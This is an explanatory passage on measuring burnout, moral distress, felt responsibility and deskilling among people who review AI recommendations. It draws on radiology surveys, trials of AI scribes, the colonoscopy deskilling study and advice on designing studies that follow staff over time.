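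An office can look for its own workload threshold by comparing reviewers' workload scores with their performance. Suppose reviewers catch 60% of planted errors on days when their workload score is below 60, but only 35% on days when it is above 60. If the planted errors were equally hard to spot on both kinds of day, the office would have reason to reduce caseloads before scores reach 60.

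## Burnout, responsibility and skill over months of use

Lower caseloads can prevent overload on a given day, but a workload score doesn't measure how reviewers feel about the job after a year. A caseworker whose scores never pass 60 may still come to dread approving a machine's output. Researchers study such lasting effects as burnout, which the World Health Organization, cited in *Radiologist burnout*, describes as a result of chronic workplace stress. They also study whether people feel in control of their work, take the blame for the AI's failures, and can still do the job without it.

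### Scoring burnout

The best-known questionnaire is the Maslach Burnout Inventory, which Christina Maslach and Susan Jackson published in 1981. The version for people who work with patients or clients has 22 statements, each rated by how often it applies, from 0 (never) to 6 (every day). Nine statements concern emotional exhaustion (0 to 54 in total). Five concern depersonalisation, a cold or detached attitude to clients (0 to 30). The other eight concern personal accomplishment (0 to 48), where a low score suggests burnout.

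Researchers often use these totals to classify people as burned out or not. Liu, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Radiologist Burnout*, used a common rule that counts people as burned out if they score at least 27 for exhaustion or at least 10 for depersonalisation, whatever their score for personal accomplishment. A person reaches 27 by answering "a few times a month" to all nine exhaustion statements, or 10 by answering "once a month or less" to all five depersonalisation statements, and so can count as burned out without reporting any exhaustion.

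A cut-off also hides the size of a change. A doctor whose exhaustion score falls from 28 to 26 stops counting as burned out, while one whose score falls from 50 to 30 still counts. Studies that also report average scores are easier to interpret.

Many surveys use a single question instead. People choose among five descriptions, from no symptoms to complete burnout, and anyone who chooses the third or worse counts as burned out. In 2004 Barbara Rohland and colleagues compared this question with the Maslach inventory and found that it tracked exhaustion much better than it tracked the other two dimensions. The question suits a monthly check, but it may miss a caseworker who has stopped caring about claimants without being tired.

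The Stanford Professional Fulfillment Index, common in recent American trials, measures exhaustion, disengagement from other people, and fulfilment. Its usual scale runs from 0 to 4, with a burnout cut-off of 1.33, but some researchers number the same answers from 1 to 5, which moves the cut-off to 2.33. An average of 2 therefore counts as burnout on the first scale but not on the second. Changes in the score are comparable across the two scales, because adding a point to every answer doesn't affect them.

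### Distress, control and meaning

Someone who isn't exhausted can still be troubled by what the job requires. People feel moral distress when they believe they know the right thing to do but something, such as a rule or a lack of staff, stops them from doing it. A caseworker might feel it after cutting off a family's benefits because nobody was there to sign off on overriding the tool.

| Questionnaire | Published | What people rate | Score |
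|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of Moral Distress for Healthcare Professionals | 2019 | How often 27 situations occur and how distressing they are, each from 0 to 4 | Frequency × distress, added up (0 to 432) |
| Work Design Questionnaire, autonomy part | 2006 | Freedom over their schedule, decisions and methods | Averages from 1 to 5 |
| Job Diagnostic Survey | 1975 | Whether the work feels meaningful, and whether they feel responsible for its results | Averages from 1 to 7 |

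The moral distress measure multiplies how often a situation occurs by how much distress it causes, so one that occurs often (3) and causes great distress (4) adds 12 points. A situation adds nothing if it never occurs, or if it occurs constantly but no longer troubles the person. A falling total could therefore mean that an office has fixed its problems or that its staff have become used to them. Looking at frequency and distress separately would tell the two apart.

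The autonomy questions suit AI-assisted work because they measure different kinds of freedom separately. A caseworker may choose when to open each file but have little real say in the decision, and an overall job-control score could hide that.

Researchers developed and validated all these questionnaires, including the burnout ones, before AI recommendations were routine in most jobs. The questions still make sense, but people may understand them differently now. A reviewer who signs 200 decisions a day might agree that the job involves making many decisions, even if the software makes nearly all of them. Interviewing a few reviewers about their answers would show how they understood the questions.

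In a small study, *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) asked psychologists and computer scientists to check an AI's marking of student answers. Participants had 20 minutes for 82 answers, less than 15 seconds each. They often tried to check every answer, which they found frustrating and ineffective. They preferred to look for the AI's typical mistakes or to make sure that borderline students got a fair mark. They also wanted to know exactly what their role was and to feel that they contributed something. The workshops were short and the task was invented, so the findings can suggest what to ask reviewers about but don't show how reviewers feel after a year.

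### Burnout among radiologists who use AI

Liu and colleagues' survey is the largest study here of burnout among people who use AI to help them decide. Between May and October 2023, 6,726 radiologists in Chinese hospitals completed the Maslach inventory, 89% of those invited. The AI group was the 3,017 who regularly or consistently used AI to read images.

Before adjustment, 42.9% of the AI group and 37.3% of the others were burned out. But the AI group also worked longer hours (a median of 45 a week against 40) and read more images (131 a day against 100). After the researchers weighted the two groups to make them similar in characteristics like these, the burnout rates were 40.9% and 38.6%. The remaining gap came from exhaustion, which differed by an average of about one point out of 54, while depersonalisation hardly differed.

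Radiologists had higher odds of burnout if they used AI more often or had a low opinion of it. Among those with a low opinion, consistent users had 2.5 times the odds of burnout of non-users, compared with 1.3 times among those with a high opinion. Being made to use a tool they dislike may exhaust people, but exhausted people may also be more likely to dislike any new tool.

Because the survey took place only once, we can't tell whether burnout or AI use came first. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that burned-out radiologists may have turned to AI for relief, and that some people may have been too burned out to respond.

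The weighting can also hide effects of AI. The researchers evened out workload between the groups, which is right if hospitals give AI to radiologists who are already busy. But if AI leads hospitals to expect more scans per day, the correction removes part of the harm that AI does. The researchers also evened out answers about control and meaning from a Gallup questionnaire. After weighting, 56.1% of the AI group and 55.7% of the others felt that their opinions counted at work. The weighting was designed to make these figures similar, so they cannot show whether AI affects control. Before weighting, the AI group was more positive, at 59.7% against 52.3%, perhaps because it included more people from large hospitals.

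A second Chinese survey conflicts with the first. According to *Radiologist burnout*, Fang and colleagues surveyed radiologists and technologists at 68 public hospitals and found less burnout among radiologists who had used AI for longer. The review suggests that differences in how long people had used AI could help explain the conflict, and adds that the Maslach inventory is less well validated in China than in the United States. A simpler explanation may be that some people whom AI didn't suit left radiology or stopped using it, so the long-term users are those it did suit.

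Neither survey is good evidence that AI causes or prevents burnout, and the trials don't provide good evidence either. The review by Gong and colleagues, which supplied much of the evidence on workload, included six studies of imaging AI and decision support. All six measured workload, but none lists a burnout questionnaire among its instruments, and three lasted a single session.

The burnout studies described here also cover only health workers. Strain may have different causes among judges, social workers, benefits officers, content moderators and military operators. A moderator, for example, may suffer mainly from what the posts contain. If AI removes the harmless posts, the moderator spends more of the day on the worst ones, much as a radiologist would be left with the difficult scans.

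### Trials of AI note-taking

The better evidence is about the note-taking tools described earlier, which don't recommend decisions. They take over a chore that many doctors dislike, so the relief they bring doesn't show that checking an AI's diagnoses would also be a relief.

*A Pragmatic Randomized Controlled Trial of Ambient Artificial Intelligence* (Afshar and Baumann, 2026) reports a trial with 66 doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in Wisconsin. The researchers randomly assigned them to three groups that started using the tool at different times, so those still waiting served as a comparison. Gong and colleagues report that the combined score for exhaustion and disengagement fell by 0.44 points (95% confidence interval 0.25 to 0.62) on the five-point scale. The share with high exhaustion fell from 56.1% to 35.4%.

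The doctors were less worn out, but the researchers, quoted by Consultant360, concluded that the tool "did not significantly increase professional fulfillment", the trial's other main outcome. The share of people with high fulfilment rose from 25.8% to 41.5%, but this is a before-and-after comparison that depends on a cut-off. The main analysis used average scores and allowed for changes over time that affected everybody.

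*Ambient AI Scribes in Clinical Practice* (2025), the trial by Lukac and colleagues discussed under workload, compared two tools with ordinary practice over two months. Exhaustion fell by 0.32 points with one tool and 0.23 with the other, though chance could explain the second result. Physicians used the tools in only about a third of visits, which may have reduced the benefit. They also reported "occasional" clinically significant errors in the notes. The researchers say larger trials need to confirm the burnout findings. *Artificial Intelligence and Clinician Burnout in the United States*, a 2026 review, lists a third randomised trial, in which clinicians tried two tools in turn and burnout also fell.

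Studies without a comparison group report some of the largest improvements. In *Use of Ambient AI Scribes to Reduce Administrative Burden and Professional Burnout*, burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%. Mass General Brigham's *Ambient Documentation Technologies Reduce Physician Burnout and Restore ‘Joy’ in Medicine* describes surveys of more than 1,400 clinicians in two health systems. Gong and colleagues report that burnout dropped by 21 percentage points in 42 days in one of those systems. But *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a pilot in a single medical group, found no significant change in burnout.

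That pilot also shows why it helps to check self-reports against records. Most participants thought the tool saved them hours of work outside the clinic each week. Computer logs showed that its heaviest users saved an average of 13.6 minutes a day on notes, or a little over an hour in a five-day week. The two figures cover different people and slightly different tasks, but participants may well have overestimated the time they saved. They may also have valued looking at the patient instead of the keyboard, which wouldn't appear in a log.

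Gong and colleagues combined three before-and-after studies and estimated that note-taking tools roughly halve the odds of burnout (odds ratio 0.47, confidence interval 0.25 to 0.86). Their prediction interval, the range in which the effect at another hospital would probably fall, runs from 0.06 to 3.82, so the odds of burnout there could fall by 94% or nearly quadruple. Prediction intervals based on three studies are nearly always wide. They rate the certainty of the burnout evidence as low, partly because the participants were mostly volunteers keen to try the tools. Few studies lasted longer than three months, which is short for a condition that develops through chronic stress.

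### Who takes the blame

A reviewer may feel rested and still be unfairly blamed for a failure they had little control over. In a 2019 paper, the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls this the "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that the operator of an automated system can absorb the blame for its failure in a similar way, protecting the technology and its makers.

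One of her cases is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. The autopilot switched off after ice blocked the airspeed sensors, and the pilots, who suddenly had to fly by hand, lost control. They made mistakes, but years of relying on automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions.

A benefits reviewer with less than 30 seconds per file is in a similar position if the office holds them responsible for every wrong decision they sign. Faas and colleagues cite Sterz and others, who argue that an effective overseer needs the power to intervene, enough knowledge to see when to do so, control over their own actions (for instance, not being exhausted), and the motivation to do the job properly. A reviewer who doesn't have time to read the files lacks the knowledge to see when to intervene.

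Researchers can measure how responsible people feel with survey questions, such as those in the Job Diagnostic Survey about personal responsibility for one's work. They can also describe a bad decision and have reviewers divide 100 points of responsibility among themselves, their manager, the office and the AI's developer. A reviewer who takes 70 points but reports almost no freedom to override may be in Elish's moral crumple zone. A reviewer who takes only 5 points despite having full authority to override may be approving recommendations without much thought.

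Some psychologists measure feelings of responsibility indirectly, using an effect called intentional binding. People press a key, hear a tone a moment later and estimate the delay. They tend to judge the delay as shorter when they chose to press the key than when something else moved their finger. Researchers can test whether the effect shrinks when a machine makes the choice. Critics argue that the effect may reflect a belief that the key caused the tone, rather than a feeling of responsibility. Judging the delay before a tone is also very different from feeling responsible for a decision about a family's benefits.

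Feeling responsible is different from being blamed, which experiments measure by asking other people. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 people judged a radiologist who had missed an abnormality. They found the radiologist more to blame if an AI had detected it. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* covers an earlier experiment with 2,000 American adults, which suggested that doctors who follow AI advice on unusual treatments face less legal risk than many assume. Together, the results give doctors a reason to agree with the AI even when they doubt it.

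Two changes reduced the blame on the radiologist. One, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*, was also showing people the AI's error rates. That seems reasonable, since ignoring an AI that raises many false alarms is easier to defend than ignoring one that is nearly always right.

In a follow-up experiment, mock jurors considered a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed that the AI flagged. Radiology Business' *Medical malpractice and AI* reports that 75% found the radiologist at fault after a single reading of the scan, but only 53% did if the radiologist had read it twice, even though the patient was no better off. A hospital might adopt double reading for legal protection, so it should check separately whether the second reading catches more bleeds.

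Penn State's *How AI integrated clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* notes that the follow-up didn't explore why participants judged as they did. Participants also read about a hypothetical case, whereas real jurors hear experts from both sides and argue with one another. Radiologists can feel pressure over liability without losing a lawsuit. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some now write a justification whenever they disagree with the AI, even if it has raised a false alarm, and warns that this extra work can lead to resentment and burnout.

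### Skill with the AI switched off

People who rely on an AI for months may get worse at the task without anyone noticing, because the AI corrects their mistakes. In the worked cases, the person was right in 80% of first decisions and 88.4% of final ones. If accuracy on first decisions fell to 74% over a year while the person accepted more of the AI's corrections, final accuracy might not change. An office would discover the loss only when the system broke down or made a mistake that the person would once have caught. The direct way to measure skill is to have people do the task with the AI switched off.

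Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, used a trial that did this. Four Polish centres introduced an AI that marks possible polyps on the screen during colonoscopies. From then on, the software was on for some days and off for others, at random. The researchers counted how often 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in roughly the three months before the AI arrived and the three months after.

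| | Before the AI arrived | Afterwards, AI off | Afterwards, AI on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies | 795 | 648 | 734 |
| At least one adenoma found | 28.4% | 22.4% | 25.3% |

Without AI help, the detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). Adjusting for patients' age and sex made little difference. Doctors with higher detection rates prevent more cancers, so a fall of this size would matter if the AI caused it.

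That is uncertain, because only the second and third columns come from a random comparison. The first column comes from an earlier period, before Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022. The suspension freed the centres to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of diagnostic colonoscopies rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas, and the reason for the examination is unknown for more than a third of all patients.

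The third column makes this explanation more plausible. Budzyń and colleagues cite a meta-analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised detection by about 8 points. If the patients and the doctors' skills had stayed the same, the rate with AI should have been around 36%, but it was 25.3%. The doctors may have become less careful even when the AI was on, or the second group of patients may have been healthier, but the figures don't show which.

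The two centres with the highest rates at the start also had the largest falls. This could be regression to the mean, the tendency for unusually high results to be followed by more ordinary ones. The doctors averaged about 42 examinations each before the AI and 34 after, which is too few to tell which of them got worse. Chance alone can move a rate based on 42 examinations by more than 13 points in either direction. The number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, but these are so rare that the study could have missed a fall of nearly half.

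Even if the AI did cause the drop, the doctors may not have lost skill. They had been practising for 27.6 years on average and are unlikely to have forgotten within three months how to spot a polyp. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that the doctors became less motivated and less focused without the AI, and cite a mammography experiment in which readers detected less when they expected AI support. Following the doctors through a longer break from the AI would help to distinguish the two explanations, because concentration might return after a week or two, while skill would take practice to rebuild.

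The study also raises a doubt about trials that compare doctors' AI-assisted work with the same doctors' unassisted work. The AI seems to add 2.9 points if we compare the second and third columns. But doctors using the AI did 3.1 points worse than before it arrived (first column), although chance could explain that difference. If using AI makes people worse at working without it, such trials will exaggerate its benefit.

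Budzyń and colleagues call for randomised crossover trials, in which doctors work for a period with AI and a period without it, in random order. Each period would have to be long enough for skills to change, and doctors who start with AI might carry its effects into the period without it. A group that never uses the AI would give a cleaner comparison.

An office could track skill by having reviewers decide past cases whose answers it has checked. It should tell them that no recommendation will appear, because people may try less hard when they expect one, as a trial by Bentegeac and colleagues suggested. For the same reason, first decisions from a two-step protocol are a weaker substitute. If 30 reviewers each decided 40 cases, the margin of error for their combined accuracy would be a little over two percentage points, or somewhat more if they differ widely in skill. That is precise enough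 to detect a fall from 80% to 74%, provided the later cases are no harder than the earlier ones.

### Designing a study that lasts

A study of wellbeing over a year or two faces the same difficulty as the Polish one, since many things besides the AI will change. An agency could introduce a tool in half its branches and make the others wait six months. Staff would complete the Maslach inventory before the tool arrives and again at the end of the six months.

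| Branches | Average exhaustion before | Average exhaustion after six months |
|---|---|---|
| Received the tool | 20 | 26 |
| Still waiting | 20 | 24 |

Exhaustion rose by six points in the first group, but it also rose by four points where there was no tool, perhaps because of a reorganisation, so the tool accounts for only about two points. If the agency had only surveyed the first group before and after, it would have attributed all six to the tool. The agency should decide at random which branches get the tool first, because managers may otherwise start with the branches that are coping best or worst.

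This is a staggered introduction, like the one in Wisconsin, and it works well when an employer plans to give everyone the tool eventually. But the comparison ends once the last branch starts using it. To measure effects after two years, the agency would have to make some branches wait two years, which is hard to justify if the tool is clearly helping.

A staggered rollout can't separate the tool's effect from that of staff cuts if the agency cuts staff in each branch on the day the tool arrives. If both are planned, the agency could delay the cuts in a random half of the branches. Tools are often introduced as part of a plan to save money. After the Wisconsin trial, the health system extended the tool to more than 550 practitioners and reduced the number who used remote human note-takers from 250 to 35, saving $4.4 million.

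The people who suffer most may also leave, which can make burnout appear to fall. Suppose a branch has 100 staff, of whom 50 are burned out, and 20 leave during the year, 15 of them burned out. If nobody else's condition changes, 35 of the remaining 80 are burned out, so the rate drops from 50% to 44% even though nobody feels better. Comparing each person with their own earlier answers avoids this error. But if the tool burns out ten people who were well before and all ten resign before answering again, that comparison misses them too.

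Survey drop-out has the same effect. Of the 451 people in the study where burnout fell from 51.9% to 38.8%, only 272 completed both surveys. If burnout fell by 13 points among those 272 and didn't change among the others, the drop across the whole group would be about 8 points.

Researchers should therefore count resignations and transfers as outcomes, and compare them between branches with and without the tool. They should also send leavers the same questionnaire, ideally when they leave and again six months later, and ask why they left. Some won't answer, so researchers can recalculate the result twice, assuming first that all of these leavers were burned out and then that none were. If the conclusion is the same both times, it doesn't depend on the missing answers.

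Staff may also hesitate to tell an employer that they are exhausted, or that they approve recommendations they doubt. Others may exaggerate a tool's benefits because they want to keep it. Nearly all of the ten participants interviewed after the Wisconsin trial said they would be disappointed or would consider leaving if they lost the software. A university or another outside body could collect the answers, store the names separately and give the agency results only for large groups. Sick leave records and logs of evening work would provide a check that doesn't depend on staff being frank, although people also work evenings for reasons unrelated to AI.

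Few offices are large enough to do this alone. A simple comparison would need about 7,000 people in each group to detect a difference as small as the one among Chinese radiologists (40.9% against 38.6%). Measuring the same people several times and using average scores reduces that number considerably. The Wisconsin trial managed with 66 people this way, but it was looking for a much larger effect. Agencies that use the same tool could agree on a shared questionnaire and schedule and pool their results.
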